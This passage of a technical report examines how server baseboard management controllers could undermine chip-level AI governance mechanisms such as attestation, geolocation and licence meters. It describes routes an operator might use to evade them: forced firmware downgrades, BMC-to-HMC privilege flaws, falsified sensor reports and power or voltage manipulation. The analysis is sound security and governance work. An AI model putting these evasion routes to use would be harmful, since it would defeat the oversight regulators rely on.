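# Baseboard management controllers and the security of AI chip governance

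## What is a baseboard management controller, and what is promised about AI chips?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators monitor and control the server remotely. It runs separately from the host (the server's main processor, operating system and software) and keeps running when the host is off. Administrators use it to read temperatures and fan speeds, change start-up settings, restart crashed machines and install firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) says BMCs are common in server-class computers and warns that operators often neglect to secure them.

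Servers that hold graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, also have BMCs. Several researchers have proposed governing AI partly through these chips. A GPU would show that it is genuine, that it runs the firmware its maker approved, that it is in a permitted country, or that it has a licence for the work it is doing. Each of these is a chip-level guarantee, a claim meant to be secured by the chip's own hardware and firmware. The BMC is outside the chip, but it controls the server's power and, on many machines, delivers the GPU's firmware updates. The reliability of a chip-level guarantee therefore depends partly on what someone could do by misusing the BMC.

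### Inside the controller

A typical BMC is a single chip with its own processor cores, memory and flash storage. Supermicro, a large American server maker, uses the AST2600 from the Taiwanese company ASPEED on its recent boards. This chip has two Arm Cortex-A7 cores, the kind used in inexpensive phones in the mid-2010s. NVIDIA uses the same chip for Vera Rubin, its 2026 platform for AI data centres. *Add NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC* (Huang, 2026), a patch to the Linux kernel, lists 2 GiB of memory for that controller and a 64 MiB flash chip for the boot program, the Linux kernel and a read-only file system. A second flash chip has 16 MiB for settings that can change and 40 MiB for logs. The patch also describes a direct link between the BMC and a second management controller, called an HMC. On NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards, HMC stands for HGX Management Controller.

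Most BMCs run Linux. An exception is the iLO 4 controller from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which runs INTEGRITY, a commercial real-time system, as the security researcher HD Moore notes in *Lights Out*, his survey of BMCs from dozens of makers. Whichever system it runs, a BMC has its own user accounts, separate from the host's. Wiping the host's disk and reinstalling its operating system doesn't change the BMC's firmware, settings or accounts, because they are stored in flash memory that the reinstallation doesn't touch.

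The BMC runs on a standby supply that is live whenever the server has mains power. It starts when the server is plugged in and can accept a network connection before the host has run any instructions. It stays on when the host is shut down, and according to Moore, only cutting the mains supply stops it.

A BMC can connect to the network through a dedicated port or a shared one. With a dedicated port, the BMC has its own socket and cable, and the data centre can put it on a separate management network with separate rules. With a shared port, the BMC's traffic goes through the host's network card, which sorts incoming packets and forwards the BMC's packets to it. One cable then carries both kinds of traffic, and Moore points out that the rules on the switch at the other end were usually written for the server, not the BMC. Many boards support both arrangements, and an administrator can change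 between them with a software command, so a server may not have the separate management connection shown on its owner's network diagram.

Engineers call traffic over this management path out-of-band. In-band traffic goes through the host, over connections inside the case, and often needs no password. On OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, Moore found that a program with full privileges on the host can send commands to the BMC as an administrator without logging in. Companies that rent out whole machines switch the in-band channel off because the tenant has full privileges on the host.

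### A login to a server that is off

Suppose an administrator needs to start a DGX B300, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, that is shut down in a remote data centre. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes the controls involved. The server has mains power, so its BMC is already running. From a computer on the management network, the administrator enters the BMC's network address in a browser. The request arrives at the BMC's own port, and a web server on the BMC returns a login page.

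The administrator types a user name and password. The BMC checks them against its own accounts, or against the company's staff directory if configured to, and opens a dashboard. The host has played no part so far because its processor has no power. The administrator selects "Power On". The BMC switches on the main supply, the host's processor starts, and its boot firmware begins to run.

From the dashboard, the administrator can open a remote console, which shows the host's screen and passes along keystrokes as if a monitor and keyboard were attached, so the administrator can use the start-up menus. The administrator can also present a disk image to the host as though it were a physical drive, and boot the host from it. Other pages show sensor readings, list each GPU's identifier and firmware version, and accept firmware updates. The administrator can do all this with one password, which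 is not the host operating system's password.

### Who makes the chips and the firmware

ASPEED dominates the supply of BMC chips. The Taipei Times (2024) called it the world's largest supplier and reported that its revenue in the first ten months of that year had risen 104 percent, to NT$5.04 billion (about US$155 million), on demand for ordinary and AI servers. ASPEED Technology (2026) still described itself as the global leader in August 2026. The trade press treats Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, as its main rival. In *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*, Liu (2026) reported that Nuvoton's new customers included cloud companies and startups. According to a May 2026 headline in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, an AI rack needs 120 BMC chips.

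The firmware comes from more varied sources, and a server's brand doesn't reliably show who wrote it. American Megatrends (AMI) sells firmware called MegaRAC to other companies, which adapt it and ship it in their own machines. AMI's *MegaRAC* lists server brands, contract manufacturers and the largest cloud companies as its buyers. iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware* reproduces the security firm Eclypsium's list of more than a dozen MegaRAC users, including Asus, Gigabyte, Lenovo, Huawei, NVIDIA, Dell and HPE. Dell and HPE also have their own management systems, called iDRAC and iLO respectively. Supermicro puts its own firmware on ASPEED chips.

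OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project, is the open-source alternative. It is spreading into commercial products. AMI built its newer line, MegaRAC OneTree, on it, and Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the Chinese maker H3C among the companies that now use OpenBMC or code derived from it.

Shared code saves each server maker from writing the same software, but a mistake in it affects many brands, and the fix has to reach all of them. NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in the BMC firmware of data-centre servers. The code belonged to AMI, and NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how AMI had to write the patches and coordinate them with its customers. Each customer then has to update its own servers.

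### The commands: IPMI and Redfish

A browser is convenient for one server and useless for ten thousand, so BMCs also accept commands from programs. The older standard is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 1998. It uses short binary messages: one tells the BMC to turn the host on, another asks for the reading of a temperature sensor. Each account has a privilege level, and the BMC is supposed to refuse commands above it. A "User" may read sensors, an "Operator" may in most products switch the host on and off, and an "Administrator" may create accounts and install firmware. (IPMI's "Operator" is only a privilege level. The operator in the ordinary sense, the company or person who runs the server, normally holds the administrator's password.)

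Redfish, the newer standard, dates from 2015 and works like a web service. Everything the BMC manages has an address, and a program reads or changes it with an ordinary encrypted web request. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* gives examples for the DGX B200, another GPU server, where one request can set a new password for an account and another restarts the BMC. Current servers generally offer both Redfish and IPMI. A data centre that has moved all its tools to Redfish may still have IPMI switched on, and so be exposed to any weaknesses in that older protocol.

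### Signing, roots of trust, rollback and attestation

The BMC can install firmware for itself and other components, so a server needs a way to tell good firmware from bad, usually firmware signing. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature over the firmware file, and the device holds a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot produce one. If an intruder changes one byte of a Supermicro BMC image and uploads it, the signature no longer matches and the BMC should reject the file. A plain checksum catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum for it.

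An attacker who can replace the code that checks firmware signatures can get any file accepted. The chain of checks therefore has to start with a component that is assumed to be correct, called the root of trust, which checks the firmware loaded after it. It may be part of the main chip or a separate chip beside it. On Vera Rubin it is separate, and Huang reserves the last 4 KiB of the BMC's main flash for it and assigns a bus for communication with it. ASPEED's next chip, the AST2700, will have a built-in root of trust based on a design called Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome, a website that reviews server hardware. Older machines may have no hardware root of trust. Supermicro lists signed firmware for every generation of its boards but a hardware root of trust only for those with the AST2600, which suggests that on earlier boards the signature check was done by firmware that no hardware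 verified.

A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is still safe to use. This makes rollback possible, which is the installation of an older version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Suppose version 5 of some firmware lets anyone log in without a password, and version 6 fixes this. The maker signed both, so an attacker who can install version 5 can bring back the flaw without forging anything. The standard defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. After version 6 has run, the device refuses any version with a lower number. This works only if the maker raises the number when it fixes a flaw.

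Signing controls what firmware a device will accept, while attestation lets someone elsewhere check what it is running. The device holds a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier, who may be a customer or a regulator, knows the matching public key. The verifier sends a random number. The device computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint and the number together, and returns the result. The signature ties the report to that device, the random number shows the report is fresh, and the verifier can compare the fingerprint with the maker's published list. Supermicro's *BMC Baseboard Management Controller*, the manual for its X14 and H14 boards, includes a procedure of this kind, in which the owner checks a server against Supermicro's website.

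Attestation reports have limits that affect every system built on them. A device still produces a valid report if its firmware has an undiscovered flaw or its private key has been copied to another machine. A report also covers only the components that somebody chose to measure, so a clean report from a GPU doesn't cover the BMC next to it unless the BMC is measured too.

### What governance asks of the chip

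*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) set out what such a system might require. The basic requirement is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and what firmware it is running. The other requirements depend on attestation, because a report of a chip's location or use cannot be trusted if it may come from a different chip or from altered firmware.

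**Location.** Servers at known places, called landmarks, would send the chip a challenge over the internet and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, or within about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An owner can delay the replies, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip it cannot locate. It would be much more effective for the owner to copy the chip's private key to a decoy in a permitted country, which could then sign the replies.

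The chip would run at full capacity only with a valid licence, a signed file that permits a set amount of computation. A meter in the chip would count the work, perhaps in clock cycles, and once the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner obtained a new licence. Each licence would name one chip, so that no other chip could use it. It would also carry a higher number than the last, as with the rollback counter, so that it could not be reused.

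**Reports of use.** The chip produces signed measurements of what it has done but restricts nothing. These measurements could show whether a training run exceeded a legal threshold. Petrie and colleagues propose combining the measurements of many chips into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without disclosing the details to a rival. A related idea is to verify or cap the number of chips connected to one another.

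These proposals differ in how much new hardware they need. Petrie and colleagues want to seal the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, with an additional processor that inspects everything going in and out. This would leave the BMC outside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms could instead be added to existing chips through firmware or driver updates. That would be far quicker, and they stress that delay is harmful because factories are producing growing numbers of chips without any such mechanism. But it would leave the rest of today's servers, including their BMCs, unchanged. O'Gara and colleagues also mention, in their discussion of licences, that powering off a chip could help someone tamper with the mechanism, and the BMC's ordinary duties include powering hardware off.

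### Three adversaries

Whether any of this is secure depends on who is attacking it. We consider three attackers for the BMC, who differ mostly in what they start with.

The outside intruder has no right to be on the server and starts without the BMC's password. Most security advice is written to stop this kind of attacker. The intruder must find a flaw, guess or steal a password, or first take over the host and reach the BMC from there. The operator wants to keep the intruder out, and so will install patches, isolate the management network and look for signs of trouble.

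The operator runs the server and lawfully holds the administrator's password. Ordinary computer security protects the operator, but chip governance is meant to restrain an operator who wants to hide a training run or use a chip without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues say that the users themselves could be the attackers. Strong passwords and isolated networks don't stop someone who controls both. Most of the 123 BMC flaws that Moore confirmed require a valid login, which makes them less urgent to someone worried about intruders, but they matter more here because the operator already has a login. The operator also controls the building, and so has the time and privacy to open the case.

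Operators vary in how much they will spend to defeat a mechanism and how much they fear being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three grades. Attackers in the lowest grade spend little and are very anxious not to be caught, those in the middle spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden, and those at the top spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A commercial cloud company with a reputation to lose probably belongs near the bottom, and a government that has decided to break an agreement may be at the top. A mechanism that deters the company could be worthless against the government.

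A supply-chain adversary has access to the server before its owner does. This could be an employee of the firmware company, a worker at the board factory, or a reseller who opens the box in transit. They might alter the firmware or install a hardware implant, a component secretly added to the circuit board. News reports in 2018 said such implants had been added to Supermicro's boards. A simpler attack is to read the BMC's first password. Supermicro gives each BMC a unique one, which is safer than the old practice of using one password for every machine, but prints it on a motherboard label. Anyone who handles the board can read the password, which remains valid until the owner changes it. Moore also lists the risk from counterfeit parts and second-hand expansion cards, which can send data to the BMC over internal connections that do not authenticate the sender. In AI chip governance, a state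 buying chips from abroad may fear that the seller has tampered with them, while the seller fears what the buyer will do. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the supply chain for their enclosures and processors monitored to the satisfaction of every party to an agreement.

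## How can a management controller change a GPU's firmware?

Installing GPU firmware is a normal function of the BMC on an NVIDIA server. An administrator of a large data centre can use it to update thousands of machines remotely. Anyone else with the BMC's password can do the same, including the operator whom chip governance is meant to restrain. But installing firmware doesn't by itself give control of the GPU, because the GPU checks the firmware it receives.

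### One update from start to finish

The DGX H100 and H200 are NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers. Their GPUs sit on a board called HGX, which NVIDIA also sells to other server makers. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes two trays in each server. The motherboard tray holds the host's processors and the BMC. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the HMC and the NVSwitches, the chips that carry data between GPUs. NVIDIA publishes a firmware package for each tray, a single file with firmware for many components.

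NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for these servers begins with a warning to stop all GPU activity, which can block the update. The administrator then takes the following steps.

1. From a computer on the management network, the administrator logs in to the BMC and compares the installed firmware versions with those in the packages.
2. The administrator updates the BMC itself and restarts it, which takes a couple of minutes.
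3. The BMC updates the rest of the motherboard tray, including the host's boot firmware, the power supplies and some programmable logic.
4. The administrator sends the GPU package to the BMC over Redfish and names the GPU board as its target. The BMC passes the package to the HMC, which distributes the contents to several components in parallel. These include the GPUs' VBIOS (firmware that each GPU loads from flash memory when it starts), the NVSwitches, a programmable logic chip and the external roots of trust (ERoTs), small security chips that check the firmware of the components beside them.
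5. The administrator checks that a background copy has finished.
6. The administrator has the BMC switch the server off and on again, and then reads the versions once more to confirm the change.

The background copy exists because the board keeps two copies of some firmware, so that a failed update doesn't leave it unable to start. NVIDIA explains the process most fully for its BlueField network processors, in *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations*. The update goes into the inactive copy. Once the device has started successfully from the new version, it overwrites the old copy too. (On the DGX, the administrator checks the copy before the restart.) The spare copy therefore protects against failed updates, but it protects only briefly against a bad choice of version, because it soon matches whatever the administrator installed.

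NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* allows about 90 minutes to update the firmware on the two trays, including 12 minutes for the GPU tray and nearly 25 for the BMC. An administrator can't update just one GPU on these machines because, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, the whole GPU tray has to be updated together. An intruder who changed GPU firmware this way would have to interrupt every job on the server, which its users would probably notice, but an operator could schedule the interruption and describe it as maintenance.

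On the H100 and H200 servers, an ordinary restart isn't enough to activate new ERoT firmware. Someone has to cut the mains power, either by unplugging the server or by using a separate power unit in the rack, and an intruder who controls only the BMC can't do that. On the newer DGX B300, the administrator can cut and restore the power with a command to the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for that model. The command in those instructions also resets the BMC's login to the factory default, so the server is exposed until the administrator sets a new password.

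Other manufacturers' servers are updated in much the same way. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes installing HGX H100 firmware through iDRAC, Dell's own management system. The server has to be on, because iDRAC doesn't list the GPU board when the host is off. On a GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized NVIDIA system that Lenovo also sells, the administrator sends the HMC's package to the BMC. Updating the HMC automatically updates the processor and GPU firmware too, according to Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*. These examples all involve NVIDIA boards. Accelerators from AMD and other companies have their own firmware and signing keys, so the details may not apply to them.

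### Where the BMC is the only route

On the DGX H100 and H200, an administrator can also update firmware in-band, with commands on the host. Dell offers an in-band update program for the H100's ERoT. Dell's *PowerEdge XE8640 GPU ERoT-update mislukt* explains that the program fails if the host has Secure Boot switched on, because the operating system then denies programs direct access to hardware. Secure Boot can therefore lead administrators to update through the BMC instead.

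NVIDIA's later designs combine its GPUs with its own host processor, called Grace. For Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems, NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its update tool lists the firmware that an administrator can install out-of-band but not in-band:

- the GPU
- the programmable logic chip (FPGA)
- the BMC
- the BMC's ERoT
- the host processor's ERoT
- the complete package containing all of these.

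NVIDIA also supports the 2026 Vera Rubin systems with the same tool, but the list covers only the two Grace generations.

Making the BMC the only route for firmware updates protects the GPU from a malicious program on the host, such as one run by a tenant who has rented the whole machine. It also makes legitimate updates depend on the BMC. Suppose NVIDIA releases a fix for a GPU flaw while the BMC is running an intruder's code. That code could discard the fix and report it as installed. The administrator could not retry the update from the host, and would need evidence from the GPU itself, such as attestation, to discover that the fix was missing.

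However, the BMC doesn't deliver all of a GPU's firmware. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have an internal manager, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which starts the chip's other parts and allocates its resources. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, found that the GSP's firmware usually comes bundled with the NVIDIA driver on the host. The driver sends it to the GPU during start-up. Whoever controls the host therefore chooses the version of the GSP firmware, and replacing the VBIOS through the BMC doesn't replace it. A BMC administrator might still change it indirectly, by using the remote console to start the host from a different disk with a different driver.

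Some of a GPU's behaviour can also change without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes stored settings on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including confidential computing mode, memory error correction and the configuration of the links between GPUs. A changed setting can be saved and applied at the next start. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can reach GPU configuration through the BMC, but they don't list which settings a BMC can change on a given server. A governance rule that depended on one of these settings would need to protect the setting as well as the firmware.

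### Three meanings of "reflash"

"Reflashing" a GPU can mean delivering firmware to it, choosing which of the maker's signed versions it runs, or making it run code the maker never signed, and these differences matter for governance.

Suppose NVIDIA added a licence meter to its GPUs through a firmware update, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest might be possible for some mechanisms. An operator who could only deliver firmware could install the update or delay it. An operator who could also choose among signed versions could return to the last one without a meter. An operator who could run unsigned code could write a version whose meter always showed zero, and the GPU might appear from outside to comply.

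NVIDIA lets every BMC administrator deliver firmware to the GPU. According to its documents, administrators also have considerable choice over which version to use, with at least one limit. NVIDIA designed the GPU not to run unsigned code, even if someone has full control of the BMC.

### What stops unsigned code

Two components check an H100's firmware before the GPU can use it. The ERoT is a separate chip on the board, which Gu and colleagues identify as the CEC1736, a controller made by the American company Microchip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the root of trust on the GPU die itself.

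In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer described the roles of the ERoT and the FSP. The ERoT controls the flash memory where the board stores the GPU's firmware, and it is the root of trust for changes to that memory. When the server powers up, the ERoT starts first, reads the flash and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP then checks the same firmware again, using a small program in its boot ROM, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. The engineer regarded the ERoT as more fundamental because it starts first. Some NVIDIA products have no ERoT and rely on the FSP alone.

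The FSP then extends the chain to the GSP firmware. The host's driver sends this firmware with a fingerprint of its first part, a signature and a public key. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first part, which checks and loads the rest. The Linux documentation specifies a 384-bit fingerprint and a 3,072-bit RSA signature, which no one can forge in practice without NVIDIA's private key. But because the driver also supplies the public key, the check only works if the FSP confirms that the key is NVIDIA's. Otherwise an attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and send the matching public key. Chips usually prevent this by permanently storing a fingerprint of the maker's key in the silicon, but the Linux documentation doesn't cover that step.

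An operator might edit the VBIOS to remove a licence meter and upload the result through the BMC. Even if the operator fully controls the BMC and it does not block the upload, the ERoT should reject the edited file because it no longer matches NVIDIA's signature. The operator could avoid this check on updates by opening the case and writing the file directly to the flash chip, but the ERoT and the FSP would check the firmware again at the next start. The GPU might then fail to start, so the operator still could not use it without the meter.

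In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) add that hardware prevents changes to firmware from when the GPU loads it until the next reset. They name the BMC as a route for GPU firmware updates and call the effects of its misuse potentially "catastrophic", but they still claim that the GPU will only ever run firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

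Most of the evidence for this claim comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues are independent and assume a strong attacker who can use the BMC, replace the VBIOS and physically remove the GPU. They also extracted the certificate chain from a real H100 to help confirm the order in which the parts start. But they rely on the forum answer for the ERoT's role, and their experiments covered access to the GPU's registers and the data passing between the GPU and the host. They did not try to install altered firmware. The design is sound in theory, and neither their study nor NVIDIA's documents report anyone running unsigned code on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, but this is weaker evidence than a long series of failed public attacks would be.

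The checks could still fail in several ways. Someone might steal NVIDIA's signing key, or find a mistake in the boot ROM, which NVIDIA couldn't correct in chips it had already sold. The code that checks signatures may also be badly written, as it repeatedly has been in Supermicro's BMC firmware. And signed firmware may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it while it runs, after it has passed every check. An attacker who can restore old firmware has more such flaws to choose from, and could use one to run unsigned code.

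### Old firmware with a valid signature

NVIDIA documents how administrators can install older firmware. Its update tool doesn't normally do this, but the BMC has a flag called ForceUpdate that overrides the restriction. In NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, the administrator switches the flag on, installs the older package and switches the flag off again. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B200 also has a chapter on forced downgrades. For Grace machines, NVIDIA's *Supplemental Firmware Update Examples* covers forced downgrades of whole trays on the GH200 and of selected components on the GB200.

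Vendors have good reason to allow downgrades. New firmware sometimes breaks things, and an operator with a thousand failing servers needs to be able to reinstall the version that worked. NVIDIA evidently expects customers to downgrade, because it tells administrators in the DGX B300 release notes to clear a database after every BMC downgrade. On NVIDIA's network switches, which also have BMCs, the update interface ignores version numbers, although NVIDIA warns customers to use it only for the boot firmware and only as a last resort.

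A hostile BMC administrator can switch the flag on, so the old version is blocked only if the GPU or its ERoT rejects it even when the BMC requests it. That would take something like the hardware counter described earlier, kept where the BMC can't reset it.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that rollback to HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers who use Secure AI, the company's name for its confidential computing features, with version 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing mode is supposed to withstand, which favours the first reading. But NVIDIA states the limit only for customers who use Secure AI, so it may not bind an operator who never does.

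Other version rules exist for compatibility rather than security. According to Supermicro, an H100 board with GPU firmware older than 1.1.2 rejects newer releases until the administrator has installed 1.1.2. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* requires a similar intermediate step on the DGX B200 because old and new versions of the VBIOS arrange their data differently, and a direct update may fail. These rules show that the update process can take account of the installed version, but they govern upgrades, and NVIDIA doesn't present them as protection against downgrades. The meaning of ForceUpdate also varies by product. On BlueField-3, it allows an administrator to reinstall the current version.

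NVIDIA lists three publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in release 1.4.30 of the DGX B300's GPU tray firmware, all fixed in release 1.5.00. If the components still accept release 1.4.30, a BMC administrator could restore all three flaws by rolling back the firmware with a file that NVIDIA published.

A licence meter would face the same problem even if it had no flaws. Every GPU sold before the meter existed would have a validly signed firmware version without it, and operators would have copies. NVIDIA would have to bar rollback in the same release that introduced the meter, for every customer, including those who don't use confidential computing. Operators could then no longer go back to the older firmware if the new release turned out to be unreliable.

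### From BMC administrator to HMC administrator

The HMC has its own firmware and administrator access. A BMC administrator can use it for certain tasks, such as installing a package or reading a temperature, but isn't supposed to be able to log in to it and change how it works. NVIDIA has disclosed two flaws that removed this separation.

NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw on Hopper boards with eight GPUs that could let someone with administrative access to the BMC gain administrative access to the HMC. The possible results include running code, shutting down services, reading information and altering data. In September 2025, Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) recorded a new NVIDIA notice about the HMC. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw with the same effect on the Blackwell-generation GB200,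 GB300 and B300. Its description is identical to NIST's except for the product names.

NVIDIA assigned the Hopper flaw to a class called "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State", and vuln.today's *Nvidia CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists the Blackwell flaw under the same heading. Engineers build debug access into hardware so that they can examine it when something goes wrong. A flaw of this class gives that access to someone who shouldn't have it, who can then bypass the usual permissions. It isn't clear from the public entries whether NVIDIA carried one mistake from Hopper to Blackwell or made a similar one twice. According to GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, the Blackwell flaw affected version 1.2 for the GB200, version 0.6 for the B300 and a development release numbered 0.8 for the GB300. The low numbers suggest that NVIDIA found the problem early in the life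 of the B300 and GB300.

| | CVE-2024-0114 | CVE-2025-23337 |
|---|---|---|
| Boards affected | Hopper, eight GPUs | GB200, GB300, B300 |
| Published | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Access needed first | BMC administrator | BMC administrator |
| Access gained | HMC administrator | HMC administrator |
| Severity (out of 10) | 8.1, high | 6.7, medium |

The difference in severity comes mostly from how the flaws were scored. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) reproduces the detailed ratings for the Hopper flaw, which treat it as crossing a boundary from one component into another, and the formula adds points for that. The ratings for the Blackwell flaw treat the damage as staying within one component, although the attacker makes the same move from the BMC to the HMC. If it were scored as a boundary crossing, the Blackwell flaw would get 8.2. Both scores are also lowered because the attacker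 must already be a BMC administrator. A chip's operator already has that role, so the scores understate how useful these flaws would be for evading chip governance.

Someone who controls the BMC could already deliver packages and force downgrades, so also controlling the HMC would give them a limited further advantage. As HMC administrator, they might be able to run their own code on the last management computer before the GPUs. That code could discard updates, send the GPUs commands that the BMC's interface doesn't offer, or falsify the versions and temperatures that the HMC reports. Even an uncompromised BMC would pass on the false readings without flagging a problem. An intruder might also be harder to remove, because reinstalling the BMC's firmware doesn't reinstall the HMC's. All of this is inferred from the HMC's position and duties, since neither entry describes an actual attack.

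Controlling the HMC still doesn't give an attacker NVIDIA's signing key, and the ERoT and FSP would still check the GPU's firmware. Neither entry reports that an attacker used the HMC to run unsigned code on a GPU, copy its private key or read a tenant's data in confidential computing mode. According to *CVE-2025-23337*, an entry on the website Exploit Intel, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation of the Blackwell flaw but rated its potential technical impact as "total". That rating probably applies to the HMC itself.

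In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another fault, this time in a B300 microcontroller listed as the CX8 MCU. It could let an attacker change settings and put the device into a bad state, and the likely results are denial of service or altered data. *CVE-2025-33242* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the fault a severity score of 5.9. The CX8 MCU is a different controller from the HMC, but the fault has a related cause. GCVE (2026) classes it as debug modes overriding a hardware lock. CISA again recorded no exploitation.

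Later release notes for the DGX B300 give less detail. NVIDIA says only that GPU tray release 1.5.10 contains security updates for "potential vulnerabilities", and it identifies a flaw fixed in BMC release 01.02.08 only by its catalogue number, CVE-2026-98432. Companies often withhold details so that customers can install a fix before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. But a regulator setting a minimum permitted firmware version would not know what was wrong with the earlier ones.

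## What can a management controller do with power and sensors?

A BMC can affect a GPU without changing its firmware. It switches the server's power on and off, limits how much power the components can draw, and collects the readings that administrators use to judge what the machine is doing. The signature checks on GPU firmware don't protect these functions, because they apply only to code, not to power limits or temperature readings.

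### The wires between the BMC and the chips

A server's power supplies convert mains electricity to one main voltage, often 12 or 54 volts. Processors and GPUs need about one volt, so circuits near each chip, called voltage regulators, make the final conversion. The regulators have to start in the right order. Each chip also has a reset line, a wire that holds the chip in its starting state until its supply is steady. Programmable logic on the board usually runs this sequence, and the BMC signals it to begin.

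The BMC sends such signals through pins that its software can set high or low. Moore found that one vendor's firmware lets an administrator write to these pins directly, which can reset chips or change their "straps", the pins whose state at start-up selects a chip's options.

For finer control, the BMC uses management buses, which are slow connections shared by many chips. Most follow a two-wire standard called I2C. A message on an I2C bus starts with the address of the receiving device, followed by a register number and the data to read or write. PMBus, a version for power equipment that more than 40 companies have adopted, adds standard commands for reading a regulator's voltage and temperature and for changing its output. The message format has no field for authenticating the sender, so a regulator will normally carry out commands from any device on its bus.

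### Commands and privilege levels

In the 2026 survey, Moore catalogued 1,294 distinct IPMI commands, from 19 vendors, that let a BMC read or control part of the host. The table shows the lowest privilege level the firmware assigns to several of them.

| Command | Lowest level | Where found |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the host on or off | Operator | 24 of 25 products |
| Choose the disk the host starts from | Operator | 25 of 26 products |
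| Change an AMD host processor's power and heat limits | User | Six vendors |
| Most vendor-specific commands | Administrator | General pattern |

These are the levels written in the firmware, and Moore cautions that a device may enforce something different. The AMD entry is still surprising, because the User level is meant for reading sensors. *IPMI OEM Command Format*, part of the documentation for openUBMC, a BMC firmware that Huawei uses, explicitly excludes resets and power control from that level. On six vendors' machines, a User account could apparently slow the host's processor, which would also slow any GPUs waiting for data from it.

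Administrators can limit each GPU's power through the BMC. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a GPU gets power limits from its VBIOS, a tool on the host, and an out-of-band channel that the BMC uses, and it applies the strictest one. A BMC administrator can therefore slow a GPU down in a way that nobody on the host can reverse, but can't push it past the maximum in its signed firmware. In NVIDIA's example, a GPU with a default limit of 700 watts accepts settings from 200 to 1,000 watts, and capping the whole server at 6 kilowatts brings each GPU down to 562 watts.

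NVIDIA's power-management software logs in to each BMC, reads the power draw and sets new limits for GPUs, processors and memory, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*. On some Lenovo servers, an administrator sets the GPU cap by sending the BMC an IPMI command, a procedure that Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* reserves for trained staff. If the command follows the general pattern in Moore's survey, it needs an Administrator account.

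The BMC usually also controls the fans, speeding them up as the GPUs get hotter. Administrators can override this on some machines. Lenovo's *smm ipmi command* lists fan modes for a chassis shared by several servers, including a mode that keeps the fans between 10 and 20 percent of full power. An intruder could use such a mode to let the GPUs heat up. Data-centre GPUs slow themselves down near their temperature limit and shut off if they get hotter still, so the likely result is lost work and some extra wear rather than a fire.

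### How two researchers used a BMC to break a processor

Vendors intended administrators to use power caps and fan modes, but a BMC can also control power in ways no vendor intended. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used a BMC to change the voltage of a server's main processor, extracting a secret key from it in one experiment and destroying the processor in another.

They worked mainly on the X11SSL-CF, a widely used Supermicro board, with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED AST2400 BMC. The processor normally sets its regulator's voltage over a private connection, but a command sent over PMBus can override that setting. Supermicro had connected the regulator's PMBus to the board's general management bus, which the BMC and the host also use. Two jumpers could disconnect it, but the manual didn't document them.

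Chen and Oswald found three ways for software to reach the regulator:

- Someone with the BMC's password could install altered BMC firmware over the network.
- A program with full privileges on the host could install the same firmware in-band, without the password.
- Either of them could use a standard IPMI function that forwards messages to the management buses, and leave the firmware unchanged.

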